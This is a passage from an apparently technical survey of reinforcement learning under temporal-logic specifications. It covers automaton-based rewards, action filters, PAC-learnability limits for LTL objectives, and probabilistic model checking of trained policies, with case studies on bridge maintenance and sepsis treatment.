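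A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task is hard to find by trial and error. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) addresses this with a tool called SPECTRL. Its language has four constructs: achieve a condition, ensure a condition throughout, do one task and then another, and do either of two tasks. The office requirement is "achieve coffee, then achieve office, ensuring no breakage". SPECTRL compiles this specification into a task monitor, which is an automaton with registers that store real numbers.

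The registers measure how well the robot satisfies each part of the specification. Reaching a point scores 1 minus the distance to it, and avoiding a region scores the smallest distance to that region during the run. The score for a finished task is the lowest score among its parts, and it is positive exactly when the run satisfies the specification. An unfinished run gets partial credit for the stages it has completed and for how close it came to the next one, but always less than any finished run.

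A run that scores higher than another without this extra credit also scores higher with it, so the best policy in a deterministic environment stays the same. In a random environment, a policy's score is an average over runs, and the extra credit can change which policy has the highest average. Jothimurugan and colleagues claim only that the method works well in practice in random environments.

Scoring runs by their margin can also change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy always passes an obstacle with a margin of 0.1. Another passes with a margin of 0.5 in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it hits the obstacle on the way to the final target and scores 0. The second policy averages 0.45 and the first only 0.1, although the first satisfies the specification every time.

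Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on a simulated robot with a position and a fuel level. The tasks required the robot to visit up to five points in order while avoiding an obstacle. The learned policies succeeded at least 97% of the time on every task. But on the two longest tasks, only four of the five training runs came close to 100%, and the published learning curves leave out the best and worst run for each task. The two competing methods trained policies without memory, which did poorly on tasks where the right action at a point depended on which points the robot had already visited. Without the partial credit, SPECTRL could not learn unless it happened to try a policy that finished the task.

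### Constraints on action sequences

An automaton can also describe what the agent must not do, while the reward comes from elsewhere. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) write forbidden behaviour as regular expressions. One of their constraints forbids dithering, which they define as moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. A DFA reads the actions and enters an accepting state when the forbidden pattern is complete, so acceptance means a violation.

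In the soft version, each violation has a cost, and the policy's input includes the DFA's state. The cost can also rise as the DFA gets closer to a violation and fall as it moves away. Adding the DFA's state to the input increased reward and reduced violations in six of 12 simulated robot environments. In some of the others, it improved one but worsened the other. In one navigation task, the total cost over training fell from 50% to 28% of an unconstrained agent's, but the final reward also fell, from 92% to 75% of that agent's.

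The hard version filters the agent's actions. Before the agent acts, the filter checks which state the proposed action would move the DFA to. If the action would violate the constraint, the agent takes its next-best action instead. Quint and colleagues tried the filter in Atari games during training only, evaluation only, and both. The table shows violations per 100 steps for a constraint against moving in the same direction four times in a row.

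| Game | No constraint | Filter only in training | Filter in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 13.59 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 9.74 | 8.30 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.88 | 14.62 | 0 |

The zeros follow from how the filter works, since every state in these experiments had at least one permitted action. When the filter was active only during training (the "training alone" column), the agent learned to avoid violations in Breakout, but in Space Invaders it committed more of them than an agent that had never had a filter. An agent does not need to learn to avoid forbidden actions if they never take effect. In that case, the policy complies only with the filter in place, so checking the policy alone would not detect that compliance.

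In the office, a one-step filter can keep the robot out of the gallery if moves always succeed. If the robot sometimes slips into the gallery while turning in the hall, the filter would need a model of the environment to detect that turning there is risky. This kind of filter also can't make the robot deliver coffee, because standing still doesn't violate any constraint.

Restricting actions during training can prevent the agent from finding the best policy. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) studies this problem using supervisory control theory, in which an automaton called the supervisor disables some of another system's actions. Chen's example is a wheeled robot that has a faulty motor and must not turn right twice in a row. Whether the supervisor forbids a right turn depends on how the robot reached its current state, so the robot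 can still try that turn on another visit to the state, and Q-learning's convergence guarantee depends on such repeated tries.

Other rules exclude some state-action pairs completely. On a four-by-four grid where the robot starts at the bottom, a rule that allows a right move only after two consecutive upward moves prevents the robot from ever moving right in the two lowest rows. Chen gives a necessary and sufficient condition under which the optimum of the unrestricted task can still be reached under a supervisor, but checking it requires a known, deterministic environment. The supervisor protects the motor during training, but the resulting policy may turn right twice in a row once the supervisor is removed.

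### One policy for many specifications

Training a new policy for every specification takes a lot of computation. If the automaton is part of the policy's input, a user can give the same policy a new task at run time. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) does this with a graph neural network that turns a DFA's states and transitions into a list of numbers. The policy receives these numbers along with its observation of the environment. After each step, the method moves the DFA's start state forward according to the latest events and minimises the DFA, so the input always describes what remains of the task. Once the office robot has its coffee, the input is a three-state DFA for reaching the office without breakage.

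The network can also take several DFAs as input, all of which must accept. Five requirements, each written as a four-state DFA, need 20 states in total, whereas a single DFA for all five could need 4⁵ = 1,024.

There are infinitely many DFAs and no natural choice of which ones to train on. Yalcinkaya and colleagues observe that every transition in a DFA poses the same kind of small task, bringing about certain events while avoiding others. Leaving "no coffee" successfully means reaching c while avoiding d. They generate random chains of such tasks, alter some transitions at random, and train the network on the results in a trivial environment where the agent chooses which event happens next. This way, the network learns to read automata before the policy has to learn to move a robot. They report that it generalised to other classes of DFAs without further training.

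This approach trains a policy to maximize its average performance over a distribution of DFAs, so a policy that fails completely on one specification in fifty can still average 98% success. Changing a single transition can turn a DFA into a very different task, so success on one specification is weak evidence of success on a similar-looking one.

### A test on simulated robots

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) combines all three uses of the automaton, though for one specification at a time. Its algorithm, ACQL, translates the specification into a deterministic Büchi automaton. Transitions into states from which the automaton can never accept define what the robot must avoid, and the other transitions define its next subgoals. In the office, the state "no coffee" would give the subgoal of reaching the kitchen and the constraint of staying out of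 the gallery. The subgoal and the constraint can change when the automaton changes state, so a region can be forbidden early in a task and allowed later.

The agent learns two functions over the product. One estimates future reward, which is 1 for each step in an accepting state. The other estimates the worst safety margin from now on. The policy takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated worst margin is positive. To cope with rare rewards, ACQL uses hindsight experience replay, which relabels accidental results as goals, as Olivieri and colleagues also did.

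Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL on a simulated point mass, quadcopter and four-legged robot. They trained each policy for 5 million steps, repeated the training five times, and ran each trained policy for 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. They compared ACQL with a reward-machine method that uses additional shaped rewards, and with the Logical Options Framework, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal. The table gives the lowest and highest average success rates among the three robots.

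| Task | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 84–100% | 91–99% | 0–1% |
| Two goals in either order | 93–99% | 76–100% | 0–61% |
| One goal, avoiding a region | 85–100% | 0–15% | 3–4% |
| Two goals in order, avoiding a region until the first | 60–98% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Endless loop between two goals, avoiding a region | 63–83% | 0% | 0% |

ACQL's advantage is largest on tasks with a region to avoid. The other two methods discouraged unsafe moves by ending the run or subtracting a large penalty, and neither approach worked reliably. Both new components of ACQL mattered. Without hindsight replay, average success on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When the researchers replaced the worst margin with the usual sum of costs, success on the tasks with safety constraints fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

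The averages hide some failed training runs. The 60% in the fourth row is for the point mass and has a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points over five training runs of the same algorithm on the same task. Since success rates lie between 0 and 100%, three of the trained policies must have succeeded in every episode and the other two must have failed in every episode.

The formula in the last row requires the robot to loop forever, but the researchers counted an episode as a success if the robot stayed safe and completed at least one loop.

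They then trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points in a storage cabinet without touching the wall or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs. They also ran it on a real arm in a cabinet that matched the simulation exactly, but did not give a success rate for the real arm.

### What a finite amount of training can guarantee

Manganaris and colleagues prove that ACQL converges to an optimal policy, but only for finite environments and in the limit of endless training. Someone who stops after 5 million steps needs a different guarantee, usually a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) one. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the highest achievable. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions,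 but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them.

Even this guarantee is relative to the best possible policy. If that policy satisfies the specification in 60% of runs, a PAC algorithm with ε = 0.05 guarantees only 55%.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if, for some finite horizon H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. The formula o ∨ X o meets this condition with H = 2, but "eventually reach the office" (F o) and "never break a decoration" (G ¬d) do not meet it for any H.

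The proof uses two almost identical environments, which can be pictured as buildings where the office is locked and the hall has two buttons, A and B. In the first building, each press of A lets the robot into the office with probability p, and each press of B permanently jams the door with probability p. In the second, the buttons' roles are swapped. A press that neither lets the robot in nor jams the door has no effect. The requirement is F o, and the robot has unlimited time.

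However small p is, pressing the right button forever succeeds with probability 1, and pressing the wrong one forever fails with probability 1. The agent can practise with N presses, starting again whenever the door opens or jams. If it sees the door open or jam even once, it knows which building it is in. But with probability (1 − p)ᴺ nothing happens at all, and then its experience is the same in both buildings. Any policy's chances of success in the two buildings add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both. The agent can only guess, and in at least one of the buildings it will guess wrong at least half the time. To keep the overall failure probability below δ, it needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives

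N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the required number of presses is roughly 2.3/p.

| p | Presses needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million |

Both buildings have the same few states and two actions whatever p is, so a PAC algorithm would need a single N that works for every p, however small. No such N exists. For example, if the agent stops after a million presses and p = 0.00000001, it has a 99% chance of having seen nothing.

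Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that cannot always be decided within a fixed finite horizon. For each one, they find a trace whose verdict can still change at any time, just as a robot that has broken nothing so far can still break something at the next step. They then build a pair of environments in which the verdict depends on a rare transition. The result holds even if the agent can practise from any state. They also ran several published algorithms on the two-button problem, with p ranging from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose as p fell.

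The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that training will fail in any particular building. Most buildings do not contain a one-in-a-million button that determines the outcome, but someone who has only the training samples cannot tell whether theirs does.

### Ways around the theorem

The simplest solution is to set a time limit. The office skill stops after six moves, so we can tell within a finite horizon whether a run satisfies its specification, and PAC algorithms exist for specifications of this kind. Writing the requirement in LTLf is not enough, because "eventually" has no deadline if a run can be arbitrarily long.

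The two buttons show why a limit helps. With six presses and p = 0.001, even the right button opens the door only 0.6% of the time. The guarantee holds because a wrong guess makes little difference when the best policy is nearly as bad as the worst. Rarer transitions become important as the limit grows. With 1,000 presses, the right button succeeds 63% of the time, so the choice matters and the agent needs thousands of practice presses to make it reliably.

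Another reply is to assume a lower bound on the environment's transition probabilities. If the engineer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, 230 presses are enough in the button example. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) that gives a PAC guarantee for LTL when the user supplies such a bound. The engineer has to get this bound from knowledge of the building, because sampling cannot rule out a transition too rare to have appeared. An algorithm can also report the smallest ε it achieved. Ashok and colleagues (2019) do this for "eventually" requirements, but the reported ε can be 1, in which case there is no guarantee.

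A third approach changes the objective so that the distant future matters less. In geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at each step. If that probability is 0.01 for "always ¬d", the robot satisfies the formula by breaking nothing until the operator expires, after about 100 steps on average. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that PAC algorithms exist for this logic and for discounted reward machines.

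Their general condition is uniform continuity. An objective, which assigns a score to every infinite trace, is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For a reward machine with discount factor γ and rewards of at most 1 in size, the steps after H add at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to the score. With γ = 0.9, the first 66 steps fix the score to within 0.01. If a program can compute the score to any desired accuracy, the objective is uniformly continuous and the learning algorithm is computable.

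The condition also explains the earlier theorem. An LTL formula gives each trace a score of 0 or 1, and two such scores that differ by less than 1 must be equal. The formula is therefore uniformly continuous only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace determine its score.

These guarantees show that learning is possible in principle, but not that it is practical. The general proof treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state. Even with only two possibilities per step, a horizon of 66 gives about 7 × 10¹⁹ histories. The 2023 paper's definition also no longer requires the number of samples to grow at a moderate rate.

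### Rewards that are correct only in the limit

Discounting makes an objective learnable but can change which policy is best. Suppose the office robot has more time and a choice of two routes. The short route takes five moves and gives a clean delivery 90% of the time, while the long route takes seven moves and always gives one. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁴ = 0.59 and the long one 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so the agent learns to take the short route. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.86 and 0.94, so it learns to take the long one. The preference changes at about γ = 0.95, but in an unfamiliar building nobody knows this threshold in advance.

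Rewards from Büchi automata have the same problem. A scheme by Bozkurt and colleagues (2020), which Yang and colleagues analyse, uses two discount factors. Each visit to an accepting state earns 1 − γ₁ and multiplies all later rewards by γ₁. Every other state earns nothing and multiplies later rewards by γ₂. If a patrol robot returns to its charging point every k steps, its total reward, counted from a visit, is

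(1 − γ₁) / (1 − γ₁γ₂ᵏ⁻¹).

This should be 1 for every k, because the robot satisfies "keep returning" no matter how long its rounds take. With γ₁ = 0.99, we can compare a reliable robot that returns every ten steps with one that returns every two steps but has a 20% chance of breaking down at the start and never returning.

| γ₂ | Reliable robot | Hasty robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
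| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| True satisfaction probability | 1 | 0.8 |

As both factors approach 1, γ₂ much faster than the other, the rewards approach the true probabilities. At the first setting, even an agent that maximises its reward perfectly chooses the wrong behaviour.

Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. showed that some setting short of the limit gives the correct policy, but Yang et al. point out that this setting depends on the environment's transition probabilities. Although the objective is PAC-learnable at any fixed setting, the agent cannot know whether that setting is good enough for its environment, so the theorem still holds.

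An early scheme by Sadigh and colleagues (2014) had a more basic fault. It derived rewards from Rabin automata, which accept a trace if it visits certain states infinitely often and certain others only finitely often. Yang and colleagues credit it as the first proposal to use LTL as an objective for an agent that learns without a model of its environment. Hahn and colleagues later found environments in which the translation into rewards was wrong, and proposed a different scheme based on limit-deterministic Büchi automata. Training alone would not have revealed the error, because its only measure of success is the reward the agent receives.

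A high reward is therefore stronger evidence of compliance under some schemes than others. If the agent earns 1 for an accepted run and 0 otherwise, without discounting, its expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the specification. With discounting, the expected reward may still give a lower bound on this probability. A clean delivery in the office earns at most 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so a policy with an expected reward of 0.6 must succeed at least 91% of the time. With margins or partial credit, the same expected reward may be much weaker evidence. In every case, the engineer has only an average over the observed runs, so a high reward doesn't prove that the skill complies with its specification. For a proof, the engineer can hold the finished policy fixed and analyse the product itself.

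## Proving a trained skill correct in a finite model

After training, the policy is a fixed rule for choosing actions. Runs in a model of the environment then differ only by chance, so software can compute the probability that the skill satisfies its specification instead of estimating it from tests. The computation requires a finite model with known transition probabilities, which the learning algorithms in the previous section do not need.

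### The Markov chain that a policy induces

With the policy π fixed, we can average over its choices of action. The probability of moving from s to s′ becomes

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a).

This is a Markov chain, a random process with fixed transition probabilities and no choices left to make. Computer scientists call it the chain induced by the policy.

For the office robot, take a coarser model than before, in which each step is a trip from one room to another and the passage is no longer a separate place. The policy sees only where the robot is. In the hall, it chooses "go to the kitchen" with probability 0.6 and "go to the office" with probability 0.4. Trips to the kitchen always succeed. On one trip in twenty to the office, the robot strays into the gallery and breaks the decoration, which ends the run. From the hall, the induced chain therefore moves

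- to the kitchen with probability 0.6 × 1 = 0.60,
- to the office with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, and
- into the gallery with probability 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02.

From the kitchen or the office, the robot always returns to the hall. There is no time limit for now.

Let x be the probability that a robot in the hall reaches the office without breaking anything. It goes there directly with probability 0.38. With probability 0.60, it goes to the kitchen and returns to the hall, where its probability of success is again x. So x = 0.38 + 0.60x, which gives x = 0.38/0.40 = 0.95.

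A probabilistic model checker sets up one such equation for each state and solves them together. Engineers often write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds a probability bound to a temporal formula. For example, this chain satisfies P≥0.9(¬d U o), which requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot reaches the office before any breakage.

### Adding the automaton

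The formula ¬d U o also accepts a robot that arrives without coffee. The chain's state doesn't record whether the robot has coffee, so the model checker needs a product with the DFA, built here from the chain instead of the MDP. The DFA's current state and the events determine its next state, so the product is again a Markov chain.

| Current pair | Next pairs and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Hall, no coffee | (kitchen, has coffee) 0.60; (office, no coffee) 0.38; (gallery, failed) 0.02 |
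| Office, no coffee | (hall, no coffee) 1 |
| Kitchen, has coffee | (hall, has coffee) 1 |
| Hall, has coffee | (kitchen, has coffee) 0.60; (office, done) 0.38; (gallery, failed) 0.02 |
| Office, done | none, the run ends |
| Gallery, failed | none, the run ends |

The skill stops as soon as the DFA enters "done", so a run's trace is acceptable exactly if the product reaches the pair (office, done). A question about whole traces has become a question about reaching a state. Let a be the probability of reaching that pair from (hall, no coffee), and b the probability from (hall, has coffee). Then

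b = 0.38 + 0.60b, so b = 0.38/0.40 = 0.95, and

a = 0.60b + 0.38a, so a = (0.60/0.62) × (0.38/0.40) ≈ 0.919.

The factor 0.60/0.62 ≈ 0.968 is the probability of collecting coffee before breaking anything, and 0.95 is the probability of then getting it to the office. If the customer requires 95% and the engineer checks only ¬d U o, the skill passes even though it falls three percentage points short of the requirement.

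The time limit matters much more. To compute the probability of success within n steps, the model checker starts with a probability of zero for every unfinished pair and applies the equations n times. With a limit of six steps, the probability of success is only 0.45, because this policy wastes many trips.

A model checker can also compute the highest probability any policy could achieve. In this model it is 0.95, because every delivery includes at least one risky trip to the office. A policy that takes the DFA's state as input can achieve this in three steps by going to the kitchen first and then straight to the office.

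### Runs that never end

For a skill without a natural end, the specification is an automaton on infinite traces, and the calculation relies on the chain's terminal components. A terminal component is a set of states that the chain can't leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. In a finite chain, every run enters a terminal component with probability 1 and then visits all of its states infinitely often. A run's long-run behavior therefore depends only on which component it enters.

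Suppose a patrol robot leaves the hall and ends up moving back and forth either between the office and its charging point, with probability 0.9, or between the kitchen and the passage, with probability 0.1. Each pair of places is a terminal component. Only the first contains the charging point, so the robot satisfies "keep returning to the charging point" (G F h) with probability 0.9. It satisfies "eventually stay there for good" (F G h) with probability 0, because both components include states away from the charging point.

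For more complicated formulas, the model checker builds the product of the model and a deterministic automaton, finds its terminal components by a graph search and decides which are accepting. With a Büchi automaton, a component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. Persistence requirements need a stronger automaton, such as a Rabin automaton. The model checker again solves linear equations to find the probability of reaching an accepting component, which equals the probability of satisfying the formula.

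These answers can be correct but of little use. If the office robot kept making deliveries forever, with a 2% risk of breakage each time it left the hall, the gallery would be the only terminal component and the probability of never breaking anything would be 0. Yet the robot would have an 82% chance of breaking nothing in its first ten departures. The requirement is more informative if it limits the time or the number of deliveries.

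### Querying a neural network state by state

A neural policy does not come with a table of its choices. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool that constructs the induced chain by running the network. The engineer supplies the trained policy, a PCTL requirement and an MDP written in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. COOL-MC then works as follows:

1. It gives the initial state to the network and reads off the chosen action.
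2. It adds every state to which that action can lead, with the probabilities from the MDP.
3. It repeats this for each new state that is relevant to the requirement, until no new ones appear.
4. It passes the finished chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the result.

COOL-MC doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for any number of layers. The computation it needs depends mainly on how many states the policy can reach. In a benchmark where a taxi carries passengers without running out of fuel, the MDP has 8,576 states, but one trained policy reaches only 252 of them. COOL-MC did not check the network's actions in the other 8,324. The result is still valid because runs in the model never reach those states, but it doesn't apply to a taxi that starts in one of them.

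The original tool replaced a random policy with one that always takes the most likely action. For the office robot, the most likely action in the hall is to go to the kitchen, so the simplified robot would move between hall and kitchen forever. Its probabilities of breakage and delivery would both be 0, while the real policy delivers with probability 0.919. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) removed this simplification by including every action the policy might take, weighted by its probability as in the formula for P(s, s′).

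In one test, a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and must avoid falling objects. Checking only the policy's most likely actions gave a collision probability of 0.0, while checking the actual policy, with all its actions, gave 1.0. The requirement had no time limit, so even a small risk that kept recurring could have produced the 1.0. Including all actions increased the chain from 8,192 to 40,960 states and the total time from 146 to 1,313 seconds. In a road-crossing game, both methods gave a 0.7 probability of getting across safely.

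The same approach works for policies from other sources. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models that choose an action from the current state alone. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small policy networks instead of training them. COOL-MC checked each network, and the language model revised the weights if the network failed the requirement.

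One of those requirements concerned a fuel reserve, and the procedure produced a satisfactory policy in all six runs. In one run, the language model first edited the weights to match a dataset of optimal actions more closely. The network then matched the dataset in 98.4% of states but no longer met the requirement, because even a few wrong choices can violate a requirement if they occur in critical states. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed the policy.

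### What the computed probability covers

The result is a theorem about one fixed policy in one MDP and covers only runs from the stated initial state. In the office, the probability is 0.919 from the hall without coffee and 0.95 from the hall with coffee. Training the network further produces a new policy, which needs a new check.

The policy in the theorem can also include more than the network. If the network picks an action that the model doesn't allow in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first allowed action in alphabetical order. A robot that stands still in this situation follows a different policy from the one COOL-MC checked.

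Papers often call the computed probabilities exact, meaning that they are not estimated from sampled runs. Storm solves the equations numerically, and Gross notes that a small error remains. This error rarely matters unless the result is extremely close to the required bound. Uncertainty about the model is usually a bigger problem. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows that Storm can also handle models that give only an interval for each transition probability.

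The theorem covers how a policy behaves, not why it chooses its actions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) calls two policies with the same induced chain "observationally indistinguishable". They therefore get the same result for every requirement on the chain's events, even if one network relies on sensible inputs and the other on inputs that only happen to be correlated with them in the model.

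### Bridges and sepsis

Two case studies from 2026 show what such a check can reveal. In one, also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges for 20 years. Each year, the policy receives the condition of every bridge, from 0 (failed) to 9, the remaining budget and the date. For each bridge, it chooses to do nothing, do minor or major maintenance, or replace it. The budget is 10 units per four-year cycle, and replacing a bridge costs 4. The reward favours keeping all the bridges standing at low cost.

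The full model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The induced chain has 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds. Under the trained policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails within the 20 years is 3.5%, while the best possible policy in the same model has a failure probability of 0. The trained policy's result amounts to about one failure in every 28 such periods, which Gross calls slightly above the minimum. Most of the deterioration rates are artificial, so 3.5% isn't an estimate for real bridges, but it shows that 10,000 episodes of training left an avoidable risk in this policy.

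Gross also checked whether the policy neglects the bridges near the end of the 20 years, since failures after that period don't affect the reward. He altered the policy's input so that it always showed one of the last four years, but left the bridges' actual behaviour unchanged. The failure probability rose to 7.5%, which supports his conclusion that the policy had learned to save money near the end. The result also exposes a gap in the specification, because a policy can meet any limit on failures within 20 years and still leave the bridges close to collapse in year 21.

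The other study, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), uses a benchmark model of intensive care derived from about 17,000 patient records. Its states are 716 clusters of patient conditions and one initial state. Each action combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Checking the full model showed that the probability of survival is between 0.633 and 0.8751 under any policy. The probability of surviving without ever entering a state of severe organ dysfunction is at most 0.467.

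The trained policy achieved the maximum of 0.8751. Storm had already computed an optimal policy, and the network began by imitating it. Further training then replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one. The result therefore confirms that the network reproduced a known solution well enough, but it does not show that reinforcement learning discovered the solution.

Gross then removed the network's inputs one at a time and recomputed the survival probability. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered it the most. In a separate test that shuffled the inputs, the same input was the most important in 93.4% of states. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That works in a model where past doses and current condition are correlated, but it could fail elsewhere, and the problem can't be detected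 from the optimal survival probability.

In both studies, the full model was small enough for Storm to find the best achievable result, so an engineer could use the computed optimal policy and skip the learning. Gross replies that such a policy is only a table of numbered states, whereas the network takes 47 clinical measurements and could handle patients outside the table. But the check covers only the model's 717 states, so it provides no evidence about those other patients.

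### Skills with their own memory

COOL-MC requires a policy that depends only on the current state. A skill that takes the DFA's state as input can qualify if the engineer adds that state to the model as a variable. Recurrent neural networks are harder to handle. Engineers use them when the agent can observe only part of the environment's state, a setting called a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The network keeps track of past observations in a hidden state, a list of real numbers that it updates at every step. The hidden state can take infinitely many values, so building the chain state by state may never finish.

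Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, replaced the recurrent network with a finite-state controller, which has a finite set of memory nodes, a rule that chooses the action from the current node and observation, and a rule for moving to the next node. To extract the controller, they inserted a narrow layer into the network whose units can only have the values −1, 0 and 1, so k units give at most 3ᵏ memory nodes. They then ran the modified network in simulation and tabulated its moves between nodes. The POMDP and the controller together form a finite Markov chain, in which each state pairs a POMDP state with a memory node, and a model checker can analyse this chain.

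If the controller violates the specification, the model checker returns a counterexample made up of the pairs of state and memory node that are critical to the failure. The controller may need more memory, or the network may need more training. To decide which, Carr and colleagues measure how random the controller's choices are at the critical pairs. If it chooses almost evenly between actions, the network probably never learned what to do there, so they train it on new examples that start from those states. If the choices are definite but wrong, they allow more memory nodes.

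In one example, an agent can't tell three positions apart and must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory node always goes up and succeeds with probability 1/3. Because its choices are deterministic, the procedure adds a second node. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement. The office robot has the same problem in the hall, where it needs two memory nodes to distinguish "no coffee" from "has coffee".

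Carr and colleagues' largest test had 160,000 states, and the whole procedure took about 2.3 hours. The extracted controller used nine memory nodes and had a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle. An existing solver that works directly on the model ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. Carr and colleagues report results within 2% of the optimum, which roughly matches their results on the smallest problems. But on the largest maze and the largest grid that a competing solver could handle, that solver's costs were 9% and 8% lower, respectively.

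The verified result applies to the extracted controller, not to the network. The two agree approximately on the sampled runs, but they may act differently after a history that did not occur in the sample. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports values for both, so they can be compared. The network's value is estimated from 512 simulated runs, and the controller's is computed with a model checker. The table gives averages over ten training runs, leaving out the extremes, for three tasks where the aim is to reach a target. The controllers have three memory nodes.

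| Task | States in the model | Network, simulated | Controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The loss is small here, and an engineer who deploys the controller instead of the network gets a policy that the theorem covers. A leading solver that searches for controllers without a neural network reached only 0.40 on the drone task in the time allowed. Extraction worked less well when one policy had to handle thousands of variants of a model. In one such task, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When the researchers removed the restriction to a finite set of memory nodes, the substitute network matched the original again, so the restriction had caused the gap.

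Finding the best controller for a POMDP is undecidable in general for the objectives that Hudák and colleagues consider, so no algorithm can solve every case. Checking a given controller is much easier because it only requires solving the equations of a finite chain. A learning algorithm can therefore produce a controller without any guarantee, and the model checker can then evaluate it.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that extraction works only for small networks, because the number of possible memory nodes grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Hudák and colleagues partly avoid this by letting the engineer set the number of nodes, at the risk of setting it too low. Marzari and Marchesini instead analyse the network itself. For a given observation, they measure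 the fraction of the network's possible hidden states that lead to an undesired action. They prove that computing this fraction exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula.

They therefore estimate the fraction by sampling, with a chosen error margin and confidence level. A classifier trained on the policy's own runs filters out hidden states that could not occur. The estimate applies to the actual network, which is an advantage over extraction, but it covers only a single decision, not a whole trace. It also weights hidden states by volume, so it matches the frequency of bad decisions only if real runs spread evenly over those states.

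### How large the model can be

Solving the equations for a chain takes time polynomial in the number of states, so the main difficulty is how many states there are. Each additional variable multiplies that number, a problem known as state explosion. Gross and colleagues tested COOL-MC on a grid where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles. On a 10-by-10 grid, the agent and the obstacles can each be in 100 places, which makes 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations, and a third obstacle would raise the total to 100 million.

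| Benchmark | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the chain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 507 | about 5 seconds |
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 56 minutes |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 70 minutes |
| Obstacles, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | failed during checking |

Fixing the policy removed 97% of the taxi's states, because the taxi follows only a few routes. It removed few states from the obstacle problem, where the policy controls only one of the three moving objects, but it cut the transitions on the 10-by-10 grid from 119 million to 29 million. The problem could then be solved on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, where Storm had run out of memory on the full MDP. Building the chain took most of the time, because the network must be queried for every state.

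A larger computer raises the limit but doesn't change the rate of growth. The specification and the policy's memory also enlarge the chain, because the number of DFA states and the number of controller memory nodes each multiply its size.

One response is to check the policy in a much smaller model than the one used for training. Gross recommends this for finding faults, arguing that habits such as neglecting bridges near the deadline belong to the policy and may also appear in similar environments. That is plausible, but the computed probabilities apply only to the small model. Similarly, if an engineer rounds a robot's position and speed to a grid to make the model finite, the theorem applies only to the rounded model, and extending it to the real-valued robot takes a further argument.

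## Proving a skill correct when states are continuous

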